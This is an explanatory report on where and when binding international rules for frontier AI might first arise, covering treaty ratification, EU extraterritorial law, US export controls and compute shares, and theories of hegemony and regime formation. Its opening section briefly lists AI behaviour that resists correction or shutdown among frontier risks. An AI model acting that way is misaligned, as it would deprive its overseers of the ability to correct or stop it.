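# Where Binding International AI Rules First Emerge When a Few Countries and Firms Build the Most Advanced Systems

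## What counts as binding, what counts as first, and who builds frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These models write software, answer expert questions and increasingly act on their own through other computer programs. A handful of firms train them, nearly all in the United States and China, but the risks extend to other countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists as risks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capability, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. These capabilities arise in training and are present in every product later built on the model. A government with no frontier developer in its country therefore has good reason to want international rules, but little power over the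 companies that would have to follow them.

Most of what governments have published on AI is not binding. A rule is binding if breaking it is unlawful. Declarations, pledges and voluntary standards are not binding, however many leaders sign them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" has been the US government's official name for AI since 2026) is an example. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that it requires no reporting to regulators and sets no reporting deadlines. Schwab and colleagues read the primary texts of twenty jurisdictions outside the two leading countries, including the European Union. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas the study covered (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22 percent of all provisions were in binding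 law. The rest were in guidance, codes of practice, strategies and draft bills.

### Three ways a rule can bind across borders

A treaty binds states by their consent, which they give in stages. Negotiators first adopt a text, which fixes the wording but does not bind any state. By signing, a state shows that it intends to join. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies these rules, a signatory has a limited duty in the meantime to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state formally accepts the treaty's obligations by ratifying it, often after a vote in its parliament. Ratification takes full effect only when the treaty enters into force, on a condition set in the text, commonly a minimum number of ratifications. From that day, the treaty binds only the states that have ratified it.

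The condition for a treaty's entry into force matters a great deal when only two or three states have frontier developers. If any five ratifications are enough, five states without a single developer can bring a treaty into force, and it will be valid law that applies to no frontier firm. Drafters can avoid this by naming the states that must ratify. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44, and it has never entered into force because several of them have not ratified it. Naming the powerful states therefore gives each of them a veto. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first AI treaty, uses a count of ratifications rather than a list of named states.

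Treaties also generally bind states, not companies. A treaty would affect a developer in California only through the statute or regulation its own government used to implement it.

A body such as the EU can make law without any foreign government's consent. The EU makes compliance a condition of selling in its market, so a firm in San Francisco or Hangzhou comes under the rule when it offers a model to European customers. The EU AI Act of 2024 does this for "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models, typically trained on a large amount of data, that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Lawyers call such a rule extraterritorial because it governs a foreign firm's conduct abroad by controlling access to something the firm wants, in this case European customers. A firm that finds compliance too burdensome can stop selling in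 Europe, and the rule then no longer applies to it.

A state can also control what others may buy by restricting supply. Since 2022, the United States has limited sales of top-end AI chips to China and certain other countries (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). The limits affect foreign buyers who never agreed to them and may never have appeared in an American court, because the supplier is subject to American law and refuses the sale.

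In June 2026 the US government applied the same power to the models themselves. Anthropic had just extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that less than two weeks later the government directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The order came in a private letter from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the letter in one way or another covered export of the model, remote access from other countries and use by foreign nationals inside the United States, though he warned that some details had not come out. Fable had gone live on a Tuesday,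 and Anthropic had taken it offline by that Friday. The administration later lifted the restrictions, along with those it had placed on OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

The private letter to Anthropic was legally binding and immediately affected users in every other country, but it gave foreign governments no rights, duties or say. The same is true of export controls in general. Requiring an international rule to rest on agreement between states would exclude these controls, which would be a mistake if the question is who actually decides what frontier developers may do across borders.

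### Five meanings of "first"

Someone who claims that a given rule came first can mean at least five different things.

1. **Text adopted.** A legislature, a conference of states or another competent body has settled the wording.
2. **In legal force.** Somebody would now break the law by disregarding it.
3. **Covers a host state.** A host state is one in which a frontier developer is based and which can therefore regulate that developer directly. The test asks whether such a state has enacted the rule or accepted it by ratification. A foreign law that merely catches the state's firms when they sell abroad does not pass.
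4. **Constrains how frontier developers build or release models.** At least one developer has to do something it would otherwise not have done.
5. **Enforced.** An authority has acted against a breach, with a fine, an order or a refusal.

An invented case shows how a treaty's drafters, a customs union and a single country could each truthfully claim to be first. Suppose that AI models learn to imitate anybody's voice, and that every frontier developer is based in one country, Arland. In the first year, twelve other states adopt a treaty against voice imitation. It is the first text, but too few of them ever ratify it. In the second year, a large customs union, the Mern, brings in a law that requires sellers of such models to keep records. This is the first rule in legal force, but the developers already kept those records, so they change nothing. In the third year, Arland passes the first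 statute to cover a host state, which requires only an annual statement. In the fourth year, the Mern bars any model that has not passed an outside test, and two developers hold back a release. This is the first real constraint. Arland's regulator then carries out the first enforcement when it fines a firm for filing its annual statement late.

A rule need not pass the five tests in order. Arland's fine punished the breach of a rule that never altered a model. The letter of June 2026 was in force, covered a host state and constrained a release more or less on the day it arrived, but its text stayed private and there was no breach to punish because Anthropic complied. For anyone worried about dangerous capabilities, the constraint test matters most. It is also the hardest to judge from outside, because a developer can always claim that it would have run the safety tests anyway.

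### Who trains frontier models, and which states host them

Identifying host states requires a line between frontier developers and other developers. Schwab and colleagues take theirs from California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law that defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps). In their study, a jurisdiction hosts no frontier developer if, according to published estimates as of 30 July 2026, no company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model at or above that threshold.

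The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) highlights the Chinese start-ups Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai and the Chinese technology group Alibaba. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* adds the Chinese giants Tencent and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

Model counts are similarly lopsided. Lee and Hedlin, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, give 59 notable models from American developers in 2025 and one from British developers. "Notable" is a broader category than "frontier", and the count gives small and very large models equal weight. Weighting models by size shows even greater concentration. Dror Poleg added up the estimated training computation of the models in a widely used database, splitting multinational models equally between their countries,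 and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

Every other jurisdiction with any influence is known in this field as a middle power. International relations scholars have long disagreed about the term, tying it to military strength, diplomatic habits or self-description. AI writers at first used it for the most advanced economies outside the two leaders. Schwab and colleagues instead define a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate at the point where a model gets its capabilities, but whose market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models there. This definition includes the EU, as well as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample.

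France and Canada are borderline cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both below 10^26 operations of computation. Both countries therefore count as middle powers on this definition, but only just. One large training run would make France a host state. The threshold is also fixed while the frontier advances, so a firm could cross it next year and still be far behind the best. In practice, France already has the same kind of direct authority over Mistral that the United States has over OpenAI, but it lacks a developer whose models lead the field.

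Hosting matters because states that do not host frontier developers have had little success in binding them. Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample that imposes a binding duty on a model's developer to evaluate it. A host state has the legal power to regulate but may not know what to regulate. Segal observes in *The AI Balance of Power* that frontier companies hold most of the ability to develop new models and most of the insight into their strengths and weaknesses. The US government has not compelled them to share much of that insight. Lee and Hedlin note that no federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities.

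### Computing capacity and the firms that supply it

Compute, the capacity that developers use to train and run models, is the easiest input for outsiders to count because it consists of physical chips. Analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia processor. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. In May, the research organisation Epoch AI put it at around 20 million in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

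National shares of AI computing power are harder to estimate. Many writers still use the figures from an April 2025 survey of AI supercomputers by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, which put the United States at roughly 75 percent and China at 15 percent. Epoch AI now has estimates based on customs records, which its researchers could use to track chips because nearly every advanced AI chip is packaged in Taiwan. 何 (2026) described this method for a Taiwanese news site in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

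| What the figure counts | Period | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known chip clusters, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |
| AI compute, by the country where it ended up | since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Newly acquired AI compute | first half of 2026 | 78% | no separate figure | 何 |
| AI compute, by the owner's nationality | end of 2025 | over 70% (five firms) | just over 5% | Epoch AI |

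The drop from 15 to 10 percent does not by itself show that China's share fell, because the rows measure different things. Federal Reserve staff (2026), working with Epoch's data, cautioned that the Chinese entries cover only verified systems and should serve as a lower bound. Better evidence of a decline comes from comparisons within a single series. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) shows that the share owned by Chinese companies has fallen over time, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that the combined share of world compute held by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. Export controls are part of the reason. China has about 18 percent of the world's chips by number, but its chips are weaker.

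Smuggling and renting make the Chinese figure even less certain. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, roughly a third of the country's compute. Its ownership figure of 5 percent excludes these chips and any compute that Chinese firms rent from data centres abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to include everything, in two separate calculations, one adding up supply and the other working back from what Chinese models need. Both came out near 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or around 15 percent of a world total of 17 to 20 million. The agreement is encouraging, though ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude. The 80,000 Hours figure, which gives the United States sixteen times China's computing power, is therefore at the high end, and the ratio is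 nearer seven to one when compute is counted by where it is located.

On any of these counts, countries other than the United States and China have very little. If the United States has 72 percent and China 10, the rest share 18. India has 1.6 percent, according to a Hindi-language explainer from the Indian news outlet ABP Live.

Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated than its location. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's total. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, OpenAI mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. A government that wanted to restrain either developer could act through these suppliers, which are also American.

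Further up the supply chain, production is concentrated in other countries. Nvidia's chips supply over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI, and Google and Amazon design much of the rest, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI's component data show that TSMC also does the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory. The high-bandwidth memory comes mainly from South Korea. *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization* gives SK Hynix 57 to 62 percent of that market and Samsung about 22 percent, though it is an unsigned web chart and its percentages deserve some caution. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

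Each of these is a chokepoint, a stage with so few suppliers that a government controlling them can deny it to others. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have no leading AI developer, but each could stall the industry. For now, this dependence mostly favours the United States. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) found that chip production had become the main limit on new computing capacity, since factories take years to build, and argued that scarcity gives the United States more leverage. China has no substitute ready. Epoch expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

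### How far Chinese and open-weight models trail

Chinese models are only about half a year behind American ones, despite the large American advantage in chips. 80,000 Hours, comparing scores across dozens of tests, finds that the best Chinese models do about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has put the American lead at six to nine months. Rankings change more than these estimates do. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026, shortly after its release, but by mid-September newer American models had pushed it down to ninth.

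Most Chinese developers also release their best models with open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines, alter it and pass it on. The Chinese lag is therefore a fair estimate of the open-weight lag. Open release also means that even a short lag greatly weakens rules that the leading country makes alone. If the US government forbade its firms to release models with a certain hacking skill, a Chinese model with the same skill would follow in six or seven months at the current lag, probably as a free download, and no authority could recall the copies. Lee and Hedlin add that developers see far less of how people use or misuse a model once its weights are public.

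The lag also shapes the politics of rule-making. A compulsory three-month review before release would use up almost half of a six-and-a-half-month lead, which is the objection American opponents of regulation raise. In Sacks's words, "every month counts". But the lag can also be an argument for restricting release, because if only a few vetted users have a dangerous capability for half a year, everyone else has time to repair their software. That delay is the only benefit, though, unless the follower accepts the rule too.

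All of this could change. Test scores are an imperfect guide to usefulness, and China's position depends partly on American inputs, including the chips. It may also depend on distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. The United States accuses Chinese firms of extracting capabilities from American models this way, and China denies it. Winter-Levy and his co-authors describe one possible future in which American companies learn to block distillation, chip controls hold and the gap grows quickly. Rules made in Washington alone would then have much more effect, and governments elsewhere would have more reason to fear being cut off, as they were in June 2026.

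## What theories of power and institutions predict about place and timing

The American lead in chips and models could make Washington the source of the first binding international rules, or the main obstacle to them. Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1970s over how such rules come about, mostly in trade, money and war. They try to explain regimes, the norms, rules and procedures that govern an area of international life. Some emphasize power and expect regimes to come from the strongest state, or from a few strong states acting together, while others emphasize institutions and expect regimes to come from whoever has a usable forum and a draft. The classic texts predate modern AI, so it takes some judgement to decide which of their arguments still apply.

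### A single dominant state

Hegemonic stability theory gives the plainest answer, that international regimes arise and last when one dominant state, the hegemon, provides them. The idea goes back to the economist Charles Kindleberger, whose *The World in Depression* (1973) blamed the depth of the 1930s slump on a lack of leadership, because Britain could no longer steady the world economy and the United States would not. He treated stability as a public good, which benefits every country whether or not it contributes. Most governments will therefore wait for another to provide it, but a state that would gain more than the whole cost has no reason to wait. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, quote his conclusion that the world economy needs "one stabilizer".

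*Hegemonic stability theory*, an empirical assessment of the debate, separates Kindleberger's version, which rests on the logic of collective goods, from a second version based on power and national interest. Krasner (1976) gave the second version its best-known form in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*. He assumed that states want national income, growth, social stability and political power. For a state that is much larger and more advanced than its trading partners, open trade serves three of these goals and does little harm to social stability. It raises the state's income, and also its growth as long as the state keeps its technological lead. It increases the state's political power because the state can threaten to close its market, which would hurt its partners badly but itself only a little. Foreign competition unsettles its workers and firms only mildly, because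 trade is a small part of its economy and they can move more easily into other lines of work. Such a state can open the trading system by offering access to its own market, by competing ruinously against a reluctant government in third countries or, with very weak states, by using force.

Krasner compared this argument with six periods of trade history and found that it fitted three. Trade opened as Britain rose from 1820 to 1879, closed modestly as Britain declined from 1880 to 1900, and opened again under the United States from 1945 to 1960. In the other three periods, policy lagged behind power. Britain kept free trade until 1913, although its position had been weakening for decades. The United States had the world's strongest economy after 1918 but raised its tariffs. In the 1960s it kept its trade policy open even as its predominance shrank.

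Krasner's theory explains three of the six periods he examined, which is a modest record. He left open whether the United States was dominant enough to lead in the 1920s, since its share of world trade was only 26 percent larger than the runner-up's, while Britain's had once been about double its nearest rival's. The American lead over China in AI compute is far greater than either of those leads.

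By that measure the United States is the obvious country to originate AI rules, but Krasner's history suggests two limits. The United States never joined Britain's open trading system. Its economy was already larger than Britain's by 1860, and Britain could neither tempt nor force it into lowering tariffs. For the same reason, AI rules made in Washington would probably not extend to China. Krasner also considered a world of a few very large states at unequal levels of development. He expected closed trade in that world, because the less developed states would fear dependence and no one could force them to open. Chip counts suggest a world with one dominant power, but a six-month gap between American and Chinese models, with China's mostly free to download, looks more like a world with two very large states.

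A more serious difficulty is that free trade made the hegemon richer, whereas a rule that slows the training or release of frontier models restrains the activity in which the hegemon leads. Krasner's argument gives it no reason to want such a rule. Stone and colleagues summarise a darker view, from the political scientist Robert Gilpin, in which dominant powers build institutions to serve their own interests. On either account, the first rules to expect from the United States are about who may buy American chips and models.

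Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) is the best-known criticism of the theory from a scholar who took it seriously. Keohane accepted that American power had helped to create the post-war economic regimes, but denied that they had to end when that power declined. In *The demand for international regimes* (1982), he had already asked why governments cooperate if conflict is the rule in world politics. He answered that regimes give governments information about one another, make new agreements easier to reach and make cheating visible, which governments value when they expect to deal with each other for years. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, for example, had no enforcement powers before the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, but Stone and colleagues credit it with helping cooperation simply by making clear what each member expected of the others. *Hegemonic stability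 theory* adds that after 1970 growth slowed but the world economy did not collapse, and that cross-border finance expanded greatly.

Keohane's argument explains how existing regimes survive, so it gives limited reason for optimism about frontier AI, where there is little yet to preserve. He did think a few states with shared interests could build a new regime without a hegemon, though with more difficulty.

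### The smallest group that gains

The economist Thomas Schelling used the letter *k* for the smallest number of participants who gain by cooperating even if everybody else stays out. Duncan Snidal applied the idea to states in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985). If *k* is one, a hegemon can provide the regime alone, and if *k* is two or three, a few strong states can provide it as long as they can bargain with one another. Snidal objected that hegemonic stability theory assumes such bargaining away. If states can bargain, a hegemon's decline can leave everybody better off, because states that used to rely on the hegemon have to start contributing. In *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation* (1986), Hovi and Rasch considered Snidal's defence of this claim ill-founded but built a different model that supported it.

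The size of the group depends on who benefits. Suppose, for example, a regime against a shared danger costs 50 to run and brings the world total benefits of 100.

| Who receives the benefits | Smallest group that gains | The group's gain after paying 50 | Benefits to states that pay nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state receives 70 | 1 state | 20 | 30 |
| Two states receive 45 and 40 | 2 states | 35 | 15 |
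| Ten states receive 10 each | 6 states | 10 | 40 |

In the first case, the state that gains 70 pays the full cost of 50 and still comes out 20 ahead. It doesn't need to find a partner or negotiate, and other countries benefit without contributing.

In the second world neither large state will pay alone, since 45 and 40 are both less than 50. Together they gain 35. They may quarrel over the split, but each knows that the regime fails without the other, so neither can safely hold out. (The other 15 is scattered so thinly that nobody bothers to collect contributions from those who receive it.)

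The third of these worlds is much harder to organise. Five members would only break even, so it takes six. Each of the six contributes about 8.3 and receives 10, for a gain of 1.7, but each of the four outsiders gains the full 10, so every state would rather be an outsider. There are 210 ways to choose six states out of ten, which gives every government an excuse to let the others go first. A seventh member would soon leave, because the remaining six would carry on without it.

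Concentration therefore makes a regime easier to assemble, but it can also make the regime's rules harder for the leader to accept. If the regime in the first world limits a technology in which the state with 70 is ahead, that state loses 30 in advantage by obeying. Its net benefit is then 70 − 50 − 30 = −10, so it declines to provide the regime. The other states cannot take over, because they receive only 30 between them and the regime requires 50.

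The regime would still benefit the world as a whole, by 100 − 50 − 30, or 20. Two changes could make it worthwhile for the leader too. First, the other states could contribute. Since they receive 30, any total contribution between 10 and 30 would leave both them and the leader better off, though they would have to agree on how to divide it. Second, the leader might lose less if its closest rival accepted the same limit, because much of the leader's loss of 30 comes from the prospect that an unrestrained rival catches up. If the rival's acceptance cut that loss to 10, the leader would gain 10 even without contributions from the others.

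In that second rescue, the smallest sufficient group has grown from one state to two because the leader needs the rival's restraint more than its money. The United States and China are roughly in this position. A leader with a six-month advantage will weigh the months it gives up against what China gives up in return. The example assumes that both governments agree on the size of the danger. If one puts the benefits at 20 and the other at 200, they can't settle the matter by calculation.

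Stone and colleagues built a fuller model in which states contribute to a public good round after round. The leader proposes a level of effort, *a*, and every member of its coalition makes the same effort. A state of size *w* adds *w·a^b* to the good and bears a cost of *a^c*. Because *b* is below one and *c* above one, extra effort brings less and costs more. If a member cheats, the coalition produces nothing for *T* rounds and then starts again. With *Q* as the total amount of the good and *d* as the weight that states give to the next round, a member stays in when

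(Q − a^c) / (1 − d) ≥ (Q − w·a^b) + d^(T+1) · (Q − a^c) / (1 − d).

The left side is the value of contributing forever, and the right side is the value of free-riding for one round, getting nothing for *T* rounds, and then cooperating again. Who joins depends on *w·a^b*, the amount of the good that is lost when one member stops contributing. For a small state this amount is tiny, but effort is as burdensome as it is for everyone else, so small states are the first to leave as the leader asks for more.

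The leader must also be willing to suspend the arrangement when a member cheats. This threat is believable against a large member because the coalition would achieve much less without that member. Small members can cheat more safely because the leader would rather continue without them than suspend the arrangement.

In one world simulated by Stone and colleagues, where the leader has size 0.86, the leader's preferred effort rose from 2.88 to 12.34 when a large state joined the coalition, and fell from 14.98 to 13.89 when a state of size 0.02 joined last. Across their results, a large leader forms a narrow coalition that contributes intensively and builds institutions to run it, while a smaller leader forms a broader coalition with shallow commitments. These results depend on the assumption of equal effort. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that every country would join if the leader could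 set a separate quota for each, but they consider such quotas unrealistic.

For AI, this suggests that an American-led regime would start with a few capable allies and impose strict requirements on them. The requirements would have to be much weaker for fifty governments to sign.

The model also distinguishes between benefits a coalition can withhold from outsiders and benefits it cannot. The World Trade Organization can deny market access to a country that stays out, but nobody can reserve a cooler climate for the countries that cut their emissions. AI has both kinds. If developers stop releasing models that help people make pathogens, every country is safer, including those that refused to sign. Access to chips and models, though, is easy to deny. States should therefore find it easier to organise clubs that share access than regimes that restrain everybody, so the clubs should emerge first.

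### Challengers, wars and settlements

Power transition theory holds that the risk of war rises when a large state dislikes the international order and its power approaches that of the dominant state. *The War Ledger* (1980), in which A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory, describes the world as a pyramid with the dominant state at the top and an order below it that suits that state and its friends. Scholars in this tradition usually speak of parity once a challenger has 80 percent of the dominant state's strength, which Organski and Kugler measured by national output. The theory also implies that the two leading states are unlikely to write new international rules together while their ranking is in doubt, because they are still contesting the order.

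It is unclear whether the theory applies to AI in 2026. China's economy is roughly two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates but larger when adjusted for prices, so whether China has reached parity depends on the measure. In AI compute, it remains far behind. Expectations about future rank probably matter more than these measures. A leader that fears being overtaken would benefit from a rule that freezes capabilities at today's level, while a challenger that expects to catch up would rather sign later, on better terms. Agreement is easiest when neither side expects the ranking to change much, but few people in Washington or Beijing expect AI to stop advancing.

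Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, traces the same mechanism back to Thucydides' account of the war between Athens and Sparta. One subordinate state grows faster than the others and comes into conflict with the dominant one. Lesser states side with one or the other until each gain for one side is a loss for the other and a small incident can start a general war. The victor then establishes a new order. Gilpin lists the modern settlements: Westphalia in 1648 after the Thirty Years' War, Vienna in 1815 after Napoleon, Versailles in 1919 and, after a second round of fighting, the order of 1945. *Hegemonic War and International Change* (2010), the online edition of a chapter from Gilpin's 1981 book, adds that rules continue to favour the old dominant state after uneven growth has eroded the power that backed them.

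If international orders change only through hegemonic war, comprehensive AI rules would have to wait for such a war or something with similar effects. Gilpin concedes that the theory cannot be used to predict when a hegemonic war will come, who will start it or what will follow. He also warns treaty drafters that the settlement of 1919, which outlawed most war, did not reflect the real balance of power and failed.

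G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) argues that a state that has just won a major war knows its power is at its peak and can either exploit that power now or use it to secure future benefits. To secure them, the victor accepts limits on its own conduct, and in return weaker states accept an order that will still serve the victor when it is weaker. The limits have to be credible. Institutions help, and so does democratic politics, because outsiders can see how a democracy makes decisions and have some chance of influencing them. Ikenberry found more of this self-binding in 1945 than in 1919, and more in 1919 than in 1815.

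Ikenberry's logic can apply without a war if the leader expects its lead to shrink and thinks that a rule made now will outlast that lead. In the invented example, the leader refused a regime that left it 10 worse off, but it would accept if it valued the regime's limits on future leaders at more than 10. A leader with a half-year lead in AI might trade some of that advantage for rules before it shrinks, or it might equally decide that it can't give up even a month. Ikenberry's theory predicts the first response only from a government that plans decades ahead.

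### Agreement among the great powers

Daniel Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007) explains global regulation through the interests of a small group of great powers rather than a single hegemon. He defines a great power as a state or union with a large internal market, because foreign firms will adapt to its rules rather than lose its customers. Governments dislike changing rules that their firms already follow, so each great power tries to get the others to change theirs instead. Global rules are effective when the great powers agree on them.

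Drezner distinguishes four outcomes. If the great powers agree with each other and with everyone else, the result is common standards. If they agree but weaker states object, they form a club and use it to impose their standards. If the great powers disagree but have willing followers, the result is rival standards. If everyone disagrees, governments sign standards they do not enforce, which he calls sham standards.

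Bailin (2001), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, argues that a group of great powers replaced the United States as hegemon in the mid-1970s and has kept the liberal economic order stable since. Power over a field can therefore be concentrated in a group of countries rather than in one.

Drezner measures power by market size, so his list of great powers differs from one based on counting frontier developers. The European Union has no frontier developers but a very large market, and its rules can spread when firms find it cheaper to follow them everywhere, which scholars call the Brussels Effect. On this theory, AI has three great powers, the United States, China and the EU, and the outcome depends on their disagreements.

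Ramich, Potemkina and Demina (2026), in *Competition of regulatory paradigms in the field of AI*, describe those disagreements. The United States prefers market-led standards, the EU prefers law, and China prefers state control. The first two work mainly through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, while China promotes its approach in the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Ramich and colleagues conclude that all three are moving towards national control and that the international regime is fragmenting. Their evidence includes keyword counts from official documents. In EU documents, "trustworthy" appears 127 times in 2019 and 12 times in 2025, while "technological sovereignty", absent in 2018 and 2019, appears ten times in 2025. These are raw counts from one or two documents a year, some of them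 ethics guidelines and others industrial plans, so the differences reflect the documents' topics at least as much as a change in the EU's views. The broader picture fits Drezner's rival standards.

Rival standards need other states to adopt them, and Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership*, warn against assuming that the best technology will bring this about. They distinguish being ahead from leading, which for them means setting rules that other states accept. Germany dominated the chemical industry in the nineteenth century, but its methods depended on highly trained chemists and did not spread widely. The United States turned chemical engineering into a discipline and became the global leader. Fang and Zhang also point to Huawei, which sold good, cheap telecommunications equipment, yet one government after another followed an American ban. Buying a product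 does not commit a country to the seller's rules, so a state that builds the best AI models may still find that other governments prefer somebody else's law.

### Brokers, existing bodies and crises

The theories so far leave little room for negotiators' skill. Oran Young, who studied environmental and Arctic regimes, argued in *Political Leadership and Regime Formation* (1991) that negotiators produce regimes through three kinds of leadership. Structural leaders turn power into bargaining leverage, and intellectual leaders supply the ideas. Entrepreneurial leaders frame the issue, devise a formula everyone can accept and broker the deal. They may represent a small country or an international secretariat. Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian scientist who headed the UN Environment Programme, did much of this work for the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer. Young thought a regime usually needs at least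 two of the three kinds. An entrepreneur can therefore get a text written early, but the strongest states may stay out of it if there is no structural leadership.

A broker must separately choose where to take the draft. In *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (2013), Joseph Jupille, Walter Mattli and Duncan Snidal argue that governments have too little information and patience to design the best institution, so they settle for one that is good enough. They first use the institution that already handles the issue. If that fails, they select another existing one, then try to change one. They create a new body only as a last resort, because doing so takes the most effort and carries the greatest risk. A new body should therefore appear late, after easier options have visibly failed.

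Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a similar range for AI law. States can reinterpret an old rule to cover AI, as when lawyers apply the law of armed conflict to autonomous weapons. They can also add to an existing treaty or write a new framework. As an example of an addition, Tallberg and colleagues cite the 2015 amendment on automated driving to the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. That amendment may be the first binding international rule on AI in the broadest sense, but it does not apply to frontier models.

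Existing organisations have been active on AI. Using an inventory kept by the Council of Europe, Tallberg and colleagues count 154 AI initiatives by national authorities and 166 by international organisations between 2015 and 2021, with international organisations moving ahead of national authorities in 2020. The count is weak evidence about binding rules, however, because it gives the OECD's principles and UNESCO's recommendation on ethics, neither of which is binding, the same weight as the EU's legislation.

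Most power theories predict timing poorly, and Krasner tried to fix this in his own. Because policy had lagged behind power by decades, he concluded that states need a "catalytic external event" before they act on their interests. Famine in the 1840s prompted Britain to drop its tariffs on grain. The United States took up world leadership only after the Second World War, about a quarter of a century after it had become the strongest economy. Once a government adopts a policy, the policy creates groups that defend it. Britain's exporters and bankers kept free trade in place long after it had stopped suiting the country, whose power was declining.

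Historical institutionalists, who study how early choices limit later ones, call such openings critical junctures. In a short period of uncertainty, decisions that would normally fail can succeed and then become hard to reverse. Applied to AI, the idea predicts binding rules soon after a serious accident or attack, which the incidents of 2026 tested. It does not predict what the rules will require. During the Depression, Congress passed the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930, which set off a wave of protection around the world, and four years later gave the president the power to negotiate tariffs down. A shock makes action possible, but the result depends on who has authority and a draft ready at that moment.

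The hypothesis also risks circular reasoning, because historians identify critical junctures by the changes that followed and so leave out crises that changed nothing. It is only worth testing if researchers name the shocks in advance and also count those that led to no change.

Many scholars expect AI to be governed by a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no one in charge, rather than by a single regime. Climate policy has worked in much this way, through treaties, scientific panels, funds and clubs of large emitters. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that in spring 2023 three of OpenAI's founders proposed a body for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that the UN Secretary-General backed the idea. Less than a year later, the search for one central institution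 had faded. The paper argues that AI raises too many separate problems, involves too many kinds of actors and divides the great powers too sharply for such an institution. It predicts that treaties will be impossible on many AI issues in the short and medium term, so progress would start with declarations and norms, some of which might later become law.

A regime complex lets willing states move early in small groups. It also lets a government that dislikes one body turn to another or found a rival, which the Carnegie Endowment regards as a particular risk between the United States and China. But the regime complex is almost too safe a prediction, because it describes how institutions will be arranged without identifying who will make the first binding rule.

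### What each theory predicts

Several of these theories could be right at once, because they apply to different meanings of "first". Skilled brokers and existing organisations are the most likely to adopt a text. A large market can put law into force without other states' agreement. Only a host state can meet the host-state test, and the theories of hegemony and of the smallest sufficient group mainly address when it would want to do so. Testing the theories fairly also requires cases outside AI, such as nuclear technology and international banking, in which a few states also held most of the capacity.

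The last column of the table lists what would count against each theory. Hegemonic stability theory is the hardest to disprove, because a defender can always say that the hegemon will act later. If we allow for a delay of 25 years, as long as the American one after 1918, almost nothing that happens in AI would count against the theory.

| Theory | Likely originator | Timing | What would refute it |
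|---|---|---|---|
| Hegemonic stability (Kindleberger, Krasner, Gilpin) | The United States, on terms that suit it | While its lead is large or growing, perhaps after a delay | Lasting rules that constrain frontier developers and owe nothing to American power |
| Cooperation after hegemony (Keohane) | A few states that deal with each other repeatedly | Slow to start without a hegemon, but durable | AI regimes that collapse as soon as the American lead shrinks |
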